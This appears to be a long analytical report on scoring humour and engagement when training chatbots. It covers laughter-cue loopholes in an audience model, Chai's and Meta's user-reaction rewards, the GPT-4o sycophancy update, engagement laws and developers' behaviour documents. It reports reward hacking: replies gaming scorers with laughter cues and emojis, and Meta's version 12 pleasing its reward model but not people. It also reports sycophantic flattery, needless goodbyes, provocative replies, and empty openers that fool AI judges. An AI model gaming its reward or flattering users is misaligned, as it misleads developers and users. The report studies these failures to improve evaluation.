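The audience model had a different weakness. When Larson added "Haha!" to replies in 500 saved conversations, the log of the predicted probability of laughter rose by an average of 6.36 nats (natural-log units), equivalent to multiplying the probability by about 580.

The initial probabilities were tiny. Their logarithms averaged about −14.3 in one evaluation, which corresponds to less than one chance in a million. Adding 6.36 nats raises that to about one in 2,700. A listener still probably won't laugh, but the score depends on the ratio between the two probabilities.

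The partner's laughter also raised the score. Once the partner had laughed, perhaps at its own joke, the audience model was more likely to predict laughter after the next reply. Larson scored the same conversations with and without the partner's laughter. On a humour scale from 0 to 1, leaving it in added 0.10 to the scores of replies that followed a laugh. The trained model could therefore score higher because its partner was already laughing.

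Human raters have a milder form of this problem. In *Laughter regulation in solitary and social contexts varies across emotion regulation strategies*, Mitschke, Ziereis and colleagues (2025) played jokes to 41 people, following each with a video of someone laughing or keeping a neutral face. When participants could react freely, they rated the jokes 2.41 out of 5 after laughter and 2.07 after a neutral face. Smithsonian Magazine's *Ha Ha Study Shows Laugh Tracks Make Dad Jokes Funnier* reports an earlier experiment in which forced laughter raised ratings by about 10% and more spontaneous laughter by 15 to 20%. Both experiments used recordings of people, so a typed "Haha!" may have less effect.

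### Repairs that block only the cues they recognise

Larson first removed laughter only from the trained model's replies before the audience model read them. The next version also removed the partner's laughter. That version changed only the copy used for scoring, so the model could still laugh in the conversation.

To check the repair, Larson tried 14 laughter-like endings and three ordinary ones:

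| Added to the reply | Gain before repair (nats) | Gain after repair (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight common forms, including "lol" and "Haha!" | 5.3 to 7.5 | About 0 |
| "laughs" between asterisks | 7.15 | 0.01 |
| "(laughs)" | 7.11 | 2.06 |
| Three other emoji and "xD" | Not matched by the repair | 4.4 to 5.6 |

Even an increase of 4.4 nats makes laughter about 80 times as likely. Adding more emoji to the list would help, but new spellings of laughter are easy to invent. Before the repair, the ordinary ending "Nice!" added 1.19 nats, which roughly tripled the chance of laughter. A developer can't delete every friendly remark before scoring.

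These were controlled probes. Larson searched about 150,000 replies and found no sign that the trained model was using the four unmatched cues strategically. That is reassuring about this model, but each training run lasted only 200 steps, and a longer run would have given the model more chances to find the cues.

Automatic judges have similar faults outside humour. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that empty openers such as "Thought process:" can make AI judges accept an answer with no reasoning, up to 80% of the time.

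### Why the combined score rose and humour barely did

Larson judged each conversation by a combined score:

C = F × (1 − S) × (1 + 0.5T) × B

- **F** is the share of replies that stay on topic.
- **S** is the worst case of the model repeating itself.
- **T** is the humour score, averaged over the model's replies. It is 0 if the chance of laughter is about one in 100 million or less, and 1 if laughter is certain.
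- **B** is 0 if any reply contains Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters or text between asterisks, and 1 otherwise.

Larson calls the humour reward "certified retention", but it doesn't measure whether users return or whether replies are accurate. A reply with a broken spreadsheet formula could get full marks. Larson reports no tests of accuracy or calibration.

An invented example shows how little humour can matter:

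| Conversation | F | S | T | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Much funnier | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Much funnier, with one "grins" between asterisks | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling T adds 0.08, while one formatting mistake costs everything. A model can therefore improve its average a good deal by avoiding mistakes.

In the last of three training runs, C rose from 0.6516 to 0.7419, mostly because fewer conversations scored zero. Their number fell from 184 to 110 out of 1,000. If the 74 conversations that no longer scored zero averaged about 0.80, as the original model's other conversations did, they account for about 0.059 of the 0.0903 gain, or roughly two-thirds. T rose by 0.0092, short of the 0.015 target Larson had set before the run. That rise can explain very little of the gain in C, because it adds less than 0.005 to a conversation's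 score.

The humour gain is also small compared with the loophole's effect. Before the repair, adding one "Haha!" for every ten replies would have raised T by about 0.035, more than twice the target.

Larson repeated the final evaluation twice on new conversations. C rose by 0.0951 and 0.1092, and T by 0.0148 and 0.0086. The three results together suggest a real but small increase in the humour score. Nobody rated the final model's replies for humour, so the results don't show whether people would notice the increase.

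### Would a larger weight on humour have helped?

The training reward was a sum of similar components, and Larson had already raised humour's weight in it from 0.3 to 0.6 in the second run. T rose by only 0.0032, and the gain fell to 0.0001 when Larson rescored the same conversations with the repaired audience score.

One possible reason is that the other rewards were easier to earn. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained models to solve mathematics problems within a length limit. The models soon learned to keep their answers short, but at first they got fewer problems right. Halving the weight on length made little difference. Counting the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With the team's training method, this raised accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

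This supports using a gate for entertainment if sounding lively is easier than being right. It wouldn't have suited the office task, where humour was the hard part, because a gate on humour would deny the model credit for any sensible reply that didn't include a joke. Joking in every reply would be tiresome when helping someone sort a supply closet.

Easy rewards can't be the whole explanation, because in the second run, differences in the humour score accounted for most of the variation that training responded to. The problem may be that those differences had little to do with what the model wrote. Training compared eight attempts at the same scenario and favoured the higher-scoring ones. Within these groups, the features that Larson measured in the model's own replies explained only about 1% of the variation in humour scores. The partner's laughter was the best single predictor. Some of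 the unexplained variation could be wit, which is hard to capture in a list of features. But some was certainly noise, since the audience model could give different scores to an identical conversation.

Larson tested one family of models and one way of adapting it, so a better humour signal might still work.

### When people checked the jokes

Training the scorer on human ratings doesn't necessarily fix the problem. Larson also built a scorer from the *New Yorker* caption ratings. It learned to rank new captions, but on office conversations it tended to rank replies in the opposite order from the audience model. Larson compared replies on which the two scorers disagreed and more often found the audience model's choice funnier, though in some pairs neither reply was funny. Larson was the only reviewer, so this comparison doesn't establish which scorer was better.

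In the master's thesis *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals* (Chalmers University of Technology), Lange (2026) went further and asked people about the results. Lange trained a caption-writing model using a humour judge based on human ratings and a reward for surprise and relevance. With small training steps, the model hardly changed. With larger ones, it wrote the same junk for every cartoon, sometimes just "sorry", and the judge scored this above the model's earlier, varied captions. The reward for surprise and relevance brought on this collapse sooner.

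Lange tried training the judge to reject junk. The judge learned to recognise the junk examples almost perfectly, but "sorry" still beat natural captions. Like the fluency filter, the training also made the judge worse at recognising good jokes, and its accuracy on human captions fell from 81.4% to 62.4%.

The judge preferred captions from the versions that hadn't collapsed to human captions about 60% of the time. When Lange had 46 people rank captions for 20 cartoons, they preferred the human caption to the one from the model trained with the combined reward 78.9% of the time. This comparison was harder than the judge's because the human captions came from the top 10% for each cartoon. But people also showed no clear preference for that model's captions over those from the version trained only to imitate human captions, so the test showed no clear benefit from the extra training.

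A less formal experiment had a similar result. In *Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT-4.1*, a small model trained on GPT-4.1's scores learned to write absurd jokes with "bonus jokes" at the end. Its scores rose, but the experimenter didn't find the jokes funny.

AI judges sometimes do better than this. *HumorRank* (2026) reports that on difficult pairs in which both jokes were funny, an AI judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But the models that wrote those jokes hadn't been trained against that judge, so they hadn't learned its weaknesses.

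### What a human-rated score would need

A developer could avoid some of these faults by removing both speakers' laughter cues before raters see a conversation, then asking only about the last reply. Raters should judge as observers, because Larson suspects that the partner's laughter may particularly affect judges who play a participant. Since laughter may also be part of what makes an exchange funny, a second group could rate the original version to show how much the cues affect the ratings.

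The form should ask separately whether the reply is surprising, whether it fits and whether it is funny. Some of the replies should be decoys:

| Decoy | A high humour score would suggest that raters |
|---|---|
| A witty reply with its words shuffled | Aren't reading carefully |
| A witty reply from another conversation | Reward surprise that doesn't fit |
| A plain reply with an added laughing emoji | Respond to laughter cues |
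| A plain reply to a very funny partner | Give credit for the partner's joke |
| A plain reply with an added "Nice!" | Mistake friendliness for wit |

Decoys reveal only undeserved high scores, so the developer also needs a set of replies that people agree are funny, to check how many of them each new filter rejects.

Developers would usually train a reward model on even careful ratings, and that model could have gaps like those in Lange's judge. So people should also compare replies from before and after training, without knowing which are which, and the developer should report the humour result separately from any combined score. Larson saved the conversations from the final evaluation, so people could still do this blind comparison for Pebble ML's model.

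## Chai, Meta and GPT-4o: rewarding what users react to

Larson had to estimate whether a listener would laugh. A company with millions of users can record what they do after each reply, without asking them for ratings, and collect far more data than any team of raters could produce. But these records don't show why users acted as they did.

### Chai: choosing replies that keep people talking

Chai runs an app where people chat with characters such as friends, mentors and fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried to make these chatbots more entertaining. They assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating talk to it for longer and return more often. They took their labels from users' behaviour because paying contractors to rank replies would have been slow and expensive, and because they thought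 people might find it hard to rank replies by how engaging they were.

Their chatbot was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model they had trained further on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. One kind of label marked a reply as engaging if the user sent at least a set number of messages after it, usually one or two. Another marked a reply as bad if the user pressed the button for a different one. A much smaller model learned to predict these labels. For each message, the chatbot drafted four replies, and the user saw the one with the best predicted label. The chatbot itself was not trained on the labels.

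The team tested this on live users. With 12 million training examples, predicting whether users would keep talking lengthened the average conversation by 51%, and predicting retries lengthened it by 21%. A separate test followed new users for 30 days and compared them with users of the same chatbot without a reward model:

| The reward model favoured replies after which users would | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
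|---|---|---|
| Keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding longer chats did the least to bring people back, possibly because people also keep talking when a chatbot hasn't yet given them what they want, whereas pressing the retry button is a complaint about one reply. Conversation length also depends on things other than the writing, such as response time. When the team delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter.

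Chai also asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, which is closer to a rating form. Choosing replies likely to get at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, but choosing those likely to get four stars made no clear difference. About 84% of ratings were four stars, so the top rating didn't distinguish good replies from excellent ones. This is a poor test of an entertainment score, because users gave only one overall rating and Irvine and colleagues judged the results by conversation length, which favours labels based on that length. They reported no measure of accuracy.

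### BlenderBot: which reactions made replies worse

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) looked for side effects of such signals. They used 3.1 million replies that Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had given to the public in 2022 and early 2023. For each conversation, the bot generated 20 replies and a classifier chose the one most likely to get a particular reaction. Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with ordinary BlenderBot replies, and GPT-3.5 checked them for unwanted behaviour. Its labels matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time.

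| Reaction the classifier aimed for | Lead over ordinary replies (points) | Controversial | Unfriendly | Off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Any reply | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 5.0% |
| A reply of at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 4.5% |
| A joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 8.0% |

The lead is the percentage of comparisons that the new replies won minus the percentage they lost. Aiming for any response from the user, the simplest version of Chai's signal, led to the most controversial bot replies and no improvement that the crowdworkers noticed. Pang and colleagues suggest that the bot may have been provoking people into answering again. Long user responses have a similar weakness as a signal, since a user might write 20 words to complain.

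Joy, the closest of these signals to entertainment, halved the share of controversial replies from 17% to 8.5%, although off-topic questions became more common. The percentages are all multiples of half a point, which would fit about 200 replies per version. With that many, the rise in controversial replies from 17% to 24.5% could be chance, but the fall to 8.5% probably isn't. A lower share isn't always better, because a bot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects such as injustice. Joy is also an imperfect measure of entertainment, because a user can reply joyfully to a compliment as well as to a joke.

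### Meta's "love" reactions

Meta later used a positive reaction to train its general assistant, Meta AI, as *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes. Users can press and hold a message to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. Only about one message in a thousand gets one. The team chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the assistant in their second week. Thumbs-up showed the same pattern less strongly.

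The training had three steps:

1. **Predict the heart.** The team collected a million messages and included enough with hearts to make up 10% of the total. A model with 8 billion parameters read each message, with up to ten earlier turns, and learned to predict whether it had received a heart.
2. **Check the prediction.** They scored ten earlier versions of the assistant on the same prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in heart rates that Meta had seen in live tests.
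3. **Combine the rewards.** The assistant trained on three sets of prompts, each with its own reward model. Helpfulness, learned from annotators' comparisons, had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. Hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

Each of the three resulting assistants then answered at least a million prompts from real users:

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
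|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The smaller increase is less certain, with a plausible range of about 1% to 19%.

Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness at the highest weight as 16%, but only differences between Bradley–Terry scores have a clear meaning. A difference of 0.25 would mean annotators preferred the original assistant's answer about 56% of the time. The share of unsafe answers to prompts designed to provoke them also rose at both weights, from 11.4% to about 12.7%.

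People often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The assistant trained with the highest weight on hearts therefore began ending conversations unnecessarily, and it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. The assistant with a weight of 0.1 didn't repeat itself like this, but it answered one greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. Both assistants asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

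Chai's signal encourages the opposite. If a user taps a heart and leaves, Meta's reward model counts the last message as a success, while a model trained on conversation length counts it as a failure. A developer who wanted to reward entertainment would get a chatbot that ends conversations too soon if they used hearts, and one that drags them out if they used conversation length.

Heart reactions didn't seem to measure wit either. Training on them made the assistant more cheerful and increased its use of exclamation marks, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model gave high scores to messages like "Keep shining your light!" It was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so the team considered it useful only for tone and style. They reported no test of the trained assistants' factual accuracy or calibration.

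One proposed remedy is to count hearts only for answers with a high helpfulness score. That should prevent the model from being rewarded for answering a hello with a goodbye, but it would protect accuracy only to the extent that the helpfulness score reflects it.

### Meta's characters: asking annotators again

Meta later went back to using annotators' judgments for the AI characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind these characters. Trained annotators ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were, and a reward model based on these rankings provided the main reward. Predictions of whether users would continue the chat or give a thumbs-up played a smaller part, helping to select examples for the model to imitate.

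The team gave several reasons for not training directly on user reactions:

- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where thanks and flattery are common.
- They react to a final answer but not to the clarifying question that made it possible, so the reward favours long answers over questions.
- Some kinds of chat, such as romantic role-play, have a different ratio of positive to negative reactions from others, and a reward model can learn to recognise the kind of chat instead of the quality of the reply.
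- The reward model pays too much attention to how happy the user already seemed. Larson's audience model had the same fault when the partner was already laughing.

Annotators' rankings worked fairly well by Meta's own standard. Seven of the eight publicly released versions increased engagement in week-long live tests. The best results were increases of 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them, among people who used them at all.

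The exception was version 12, for which the second measure fell by 2.9%. The reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users, but only 43.7% of the time on Meta's internal test conversations. The new version had learned to write replies that scored well with the reward model but didn't please people, and its use of emojis had risen sharply. Meta now treats a reward model win rate above 65% as a warning. Reward hacking is therefore a risk with annotators' scores too.

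Emojis were also hard to remove. The team hid them from the reward model so that it couldn't reward them, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. This happened because the model being trained copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. A developer who hides laughter cues from a humour scorer, as Larson did, may also need to remove them from the training prompts.

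Annotators often disagreed about which reply was more engaging. In one experiment, three people judged each pair of replies. After training, a reward model's agreement with one randomly chosen annotator rose only from 59.0% to 60.2%, but its accuracy on pairs where all three annotators agreed rose from 66.8% to 71.0%. A developer testing an entertainment score should therefore have several people rate each answer, because a real improvement may not show up with only one rater.

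Version 7 of the characters' model scored lower on standard tests than the Llama model that Meta started from. Scores fell from 83.6% to 79.5% on MMLU, from 68.0% to 50.5% on a harder mathematics test, and from 86.0% to 66.6% on a test of simple programming. The team never tested a version with the same training but no engagement reward, so the losses may come from training on social chat in general. They also didn't report calibration.

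"Engaging" doesn't mean quite the same thing as "entertaining", and Meta's stated aim was to increase use of the product. But the annotators' task was much closer to scoring entertainment than a user's heart reaction is. Meta, which perhaps has better access to user reactions than any other company, decided that asking annotators gave it cleaner data.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A better-known failure came on April 24 and 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which had made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous".

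OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) describes how the company trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

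Changes that are harmless on their own can add up to a problem. Suppose, as an invented example, that the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.20 higher than a flattering one. The thumbs signal adds 0.15 to the flattering answer, and another change adds 0.09. The frank answer stays ahead with either addition alone, but the flattering answer wins by 0.04 with both. Testing each change separately would miss this. OpenAI published neither how it weighted the signals nor a definition of the primary signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the shift toward flattery came from the thumbs signal.

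OpenAI's tests before release missed the sycophancy partly because none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured it, even though the company's Model Spec, the published rules for its models' behaviour, discouraged it. The update did well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

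The live test was unlikely to contradict the thumbs reward because it relied partly on the same kind of feedback. If people like flattery, they will approve of it in both training and testing. Similarly, Meta's correlation of 0.95 shows that a model can predict heart reactions, but not that they measure anything worth increasing.

On Sunday, April 27, the company changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, which reduced the flattery. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, and this took about a day. It also promised to:

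- treat personality, reliability, deception and made-up facts as possible reasons to block a release, even if live tests look good
- test for sycophancy before release
- give more weight to expert testers, and let some volunteers try new versions early
- give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction
- announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

The company did not promise in either statement to drop the thumbs signal, which it described as often useful. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The promise about long-term satisfaction depends on how the company measures it, since someone can return every day because they enjoy a product or because they have come to depend on it.

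An entertainment score might not have prevented this, since with enough weight it could have weakened the primary signal in the same way. But it would have given the company something narrower to reward than a thumbs-up. A user who reads that a doubtful business plan is genius may give the reply a thumbs-up and still answer "no" when asked whether it was witty.

### Would a score have been better?

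Behavioural data has some advantages that rating forms lack. It comes from the product's users, in the situations where they normally use it. It also covers long periods, so it can show when users tire of a joke that each rater saw only once. And people can misjudge their own taste, as in PRISM, where participants' stated priorities did not improve predictions of their choices.

People can return to a chatbot for different reasons. Of four hypothetical users, one enjoyed its jokes, one liked being told that her novel was brilliant, one opens the app on the train out of habit, and one feels guilty about leaving a character alone. The company records each as a return visit. Real users have habits and attachments, unlike the simulated audiences in *Moloch's Bargain*, so a model trained on their visits could learn to give users any of these reasons to return.

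A direct question can separate the first person from the others, though not perfectly. Someone who has just received a compliment may rate everything else in the reply more generously. This is less of a problem when raters read another person's conversation, as LaMDA's did, because the compliment isn't for them. A developer could ask them separately whether the reply is interesting or funny and whether it flatters the user, then reward only the first quality.

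Raters' entertainment scores seem better for training than hearts, thumbs or conversation length. User behaviour is more useful after training, for checking whether users share the raters' taste. If replies that raters find funny don't make people more likely to return, the raters' sense of humour may differ from users', or users may already be tired of the jokes. If return visits rise but the entertainment score doesn't, someone should read the conversations to find out why people are coming back.

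To settle this, a company would need to train one copy of a model on a separate entertainment score and another on a behavioural signal, then compare the two on enjoyment, flattery, accuracy and return visits. No company has published such an experiment. Meta's two projects come closest, but they differed in product, users and training method.

### Laws on engagement-maximising design

In some places, the law now partly governs the choice between the two. China's Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services took effect on July 15, 2026. According to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), they forbid providers from catering excessively to users, inducing emotional dependency or addiction, or undermining users' relationships with other people.

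Article 2 limits the measures to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style in continuing emotional interaction with the public in China, as translated in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Just Security notes that the design rules protect users of all ages, but exempt question-answering tools and work assistants that don't involve sustained emotional interaction. So the measures would cover a companion app like Chai's, but probably not a model that explains tax forms, even if its developer trained it on return visits.

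American states have concentrated on children. California's law on companion chatbots took effect on January 1, 2026, as JD Supra's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect* reports. If an operator knows that a user is under 18, it must tell the user that the chatbot is an AI, repeat this every three hours and encourage a break, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026*. These requirements interrupt long sessions but don't restrict what a developer rewards in training.

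The governors of Oregon and Washington have signed laws that address engagement more directly (Gluck and Fryc, 2026, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*). Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from giving minors rewards or affirmations meant to maximise the time they spend with it. The engrossed text of Washington's *ESHB 2225* requires reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor.

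The rewards in Oregon's rule are things the chatbot gives the user, such as affirmations, not the scores developers use in training. But training on user reactions can produce these affirmations without anyone designing them. One message that Meta's heart model scored highly included the words "know you're loved". If a companion chatbot learned to say this to a child because it increased return visits, a court might have to decide whether the operator's purpose was to keep the child talking. A developer that scored replies for wit would find it easier to explain its purpose, unless it chose that score because funny replies kept children online.

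## OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers: the reasons given for and against

A developer's behaviour document describes how it wants its model to act, while its rater instructions tell the people who score answers what to look for. A developer might want a witty model without asking raters about wit, or ask about wit only to limit it. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading developers around the world have begun to publish behaviour documents. These developers publish far less about what their raters see.

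### Humour in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI calls its behaviour document the Model Spec. When the company released the first draft in May 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) counted tone and personality as part of model behaviour. The February 2025 version made a warm, empathetic style the default, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. By October 27, 2025, OpenAI (2025) had several sections that bear on entertainment:

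| Section | What OpenAI wanted | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Be warm | "context-appropriate humor, playfulness, or gentle wit" | Guideline |
| Be interesting and interested | Facts, anecdotes and framings that make an answer enjoyable as well as useful | User |
| Be curious | Respect for how surprising the world is | User |
| Be suitably professional | The tone of a colleague, not a close friend | Guideline |
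| Be clear and direct | No purple prose, hyperbole or clichés | Guideline |

A default's level determines how easily it can be overridden. A model could drop a guideline because of the subject or the user's tone, but it needed an explicit instruction to drop a user-level default. Under these rules, a sombre conversation was enough reason for a model to stop joking, but not to stop trying to be interesting. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) gave truthfulness and objectivity as examples of user-level defaults, so being interesting seems to have had the same formal standing as being truthful.

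The examples under these headings are more restrained than the headings. In one, a user is dreading Monday. OpenAI approved a reply that sympathises, makes no jokes and suggests planning something small to look forward to, such as a good coffee. It rejected two livelier replies, one suggesting "an epic breakfast" to make Monday feel less evil, which it called hyperbolic, and one suggesting a "Wear your comfiest socks" day, which it called not subtle. A rater asked only which reply was wittiest would probably pick one of the rejected ones, so a reward based on such ratings could train the model away from the kind of reply OpenAI approved.

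In another example, a user feels a bit sad and asks how the assistant is doing. In one reply, the assistant jokes that cosmic rays have been flipping its bits. OpenAI rejected this reply, arguably the funniest line in the section, because the model was pretending to have feelings.

OpenAI aimed for moderately lively answers. When a user asked how apps agree on encryption keys, it wanted an explanation that also remarked on how clever the method is. It rejected an accurate answer because its tone was dry, and another, in which numbers whirl in a "mathematical dance", because it was performative.

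The guidance on keeping people talking was less consistent. OpenAI wanted questions that helped tailor the conversation, "not merely to keep the conversation going". It also told the model not to wrap up a chat before the user had, while Meta's assistant had learned from heart reactions to do just that. But many of the approved replies end with a question. One explanation of why planets stay in orbit ends with a question about whether this makes the user wonder about other aspects of astronomy, which doesn't seem to help tailor the conversation. For voice conversations, OpenAI said the model should typically answer a clear, self-contained question directly, with no follow-up question.

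### What OpenAI changed in October 2026

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Entertainment isn't among them. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company is retiring most of the detailed style guidance and wants style to adapt to what people prefer. The model should still approach questions objectively by default. It can argue from a particular perspective if a user asks, but it shouldn't adopt one merely to please the user.

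OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that smarter models, which take more consequential actions, need to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI had already written in March that some rules existed only because earlier models might not work out the right behaviour themselves. A model that can tell when a joke is welcome presumably doesn't need an instruction to be playful.

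Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI policy closely, objects in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* to the removal of the sections "Be curious" and "love humanity". He would have given them more weight, and in his view they were never matters of style. A user setting can turn down a style without much loss, but if curiosity is part of how a model thinks, it could affect whether the model notices something odd in a spreadsheet. Raters who score only how lively the prose is would miss that.

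Adapting to users' preferences also requires information about them. Some users state their preferences, for example by writing "no jokes, please". Otherwise the model has to infer them from the conversation, its memory of earlier ones, or what it learned in training about people in general. As PRISM showed, ratings from a few conversations reveal little about one person's taste. If a developer drops its written default for humour, the training data determines the default instead.

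OpenAI also still adjusts style directly. On the day it published the new Spec, it updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to be more concise and less flattering, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The update applied to the free and low-cost Go plans but did not change the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described a more conversational default personality and mentioned settings for warmth and emoji use. The notes don't explain how OpenAI measured any of these qualities.

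### Time spent and emotional reliance

The October 2025 Spec had a section called "No other objectives", which barred the model from pursuing goals of its own, such as revenue for OpenAI or self-preservation. The list of examples was explicitly incomplete and didn't mention time spent in the product. In March 2026 OpenAI described the section as a commitment about its own intentions, which were to optimise responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

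OpenAI's commitment rules out rewarding a model simply for longer chats, as Chai did. But OpenAI doesn't define "non-beneficial", so an hour of jokes could count either way. The commitment also doesn't obviously cover signals other than time. The thumbs-up ratings behind the flattering GPT-4o update measure approval, and a company could use them heavily without optimising for time spent. Because the commitment concerns intentions, outsiders would need to see the reward signals to check it.

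In October 2025, OpenAI added another safeguard, a section on respecting users' real-world ties. According to the release notes, it discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. OpenAI placed the section at root level, so neither developers nor users can override it. For example, a user could ask for more jokes, but not for a companion that tries to replace their friends.

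In March 2026 OpenAI also updated GPT-5.3 Instant to use fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…". The answer about Venus that held back its strangest fact used the same trick.

### Anthropic: engaging like a trusted friend

Claude's constitution, a behaviour document Anthropic published in January 2026, allows Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging. People return to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not out of compulsion. Anthropic contrasts this with media and apps that hold attention at the expense of people's long-term interests, and tells Claude not to flatter people or optimise for engagement or reliance.

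Anthropic's constitution allows reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, and that's fine. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while helping them find support elsewhere.

Anthropic says little about humour. It hopes Claude can have fun and play where appropriate, and lists traits such as curiosity, warmth and directness, but doesn't specify how witty Claude should be. As Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic emphasises character and virtue, while OpenAI relies more on principles and rules of action. Under Anthropic's approach, a joke is good if a person of good character would make it in the circumstances, which is harder to rate on a five-point scale than whether the joke is funny.

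Anthropic explained in its 2024 post *Claude's Character* that it had Claude write messages relevant to a trait, such as curiosity, and then produce several replies. Claude ranked the replies by how well they fitted the trait, and Anthropic trained a preference model on the rankings. No human rater compared the replies, although researchers closely watched how each trait changed the model. Anthropic states in the constitution that it also uses that document when generating and grading training data.

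Anthropic used a model to score personality during training, at least in 2024. It hasn't said whether wit was one of the scored traits or how much weight the scores had relative to accuracy. In the 2024 post, Anthropic says that many users found Claude 3 more engaging, possibly because of this training, but that engagement was not the main aim and an excessive desire to be engaging seems an undesirable trait.

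### Developers that name wit or engagement as a goal

xAI took the opposite approach in marketing Grok. Its November 2023 announcement promised answers with "a bit of wit" and a "rebellious streak", and advised people who hate humour not to use it. This treats wit as a matter of taste, which users settle by choosing a product.

In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, and xAI blamed a change in the instructions that Grok received before each reply. The new instructions included replying like a human, keeping the reply engaging, matching the tone of the post and not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. xAI concluded that they had led Grok to set aside its core values in some cases to engage the user. The permission to offend may have mattered more than the word "engaging", and the instructions were neither a reward nor a rating form. But the case shows that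 engagement is a poor target without limits, since hostile users can find hostile replies engaging.

xAI described training Grok 4.1, released in November 2025, directly for style and personality. Because no program can check these qualities, xAI used strong reasoning models to judge Grok's answers and supply the reward. Grok 4.1 made fewer factual errors on information-seeking questions than an earlier model, but was more sycophantic than Grok 4 on xAI's own test. It also differed from earlier versions in other ways, so neither change can be attributed to rewarding personality. The results do suggest that developers should report factual accuracy and sycophancy separately, because a model can become more accurate and more sycophantic at the same time.

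Alibaba's Qwen3 technical report (2025) says that, for open-ended questions, preference training aims to improve helpfulness, engagement and style. It doesn't define engagement or say whether anyone scored it separately. The criteria Alibaba listed for preference labels in the previous generation, Qwen2.5, were truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, harmlessness and freedom from bias. They didn't include humour or engagement. Moonshot, unusually, published the wording of an engagement rule for Kimi K2.

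### What raters have been given

The best publicly documented commercial rating form is still the one OpenAI published with InstructGPT in 2022. OpenAI told contractors to judge whether an answer was helpful, truthful and harmless. It defined helpfulness as following the user's intention, for example by writing clearly, answering the question the user meant to ask and not rambling. For most tasks in the final evaluation, it told contractors to put truth and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness.

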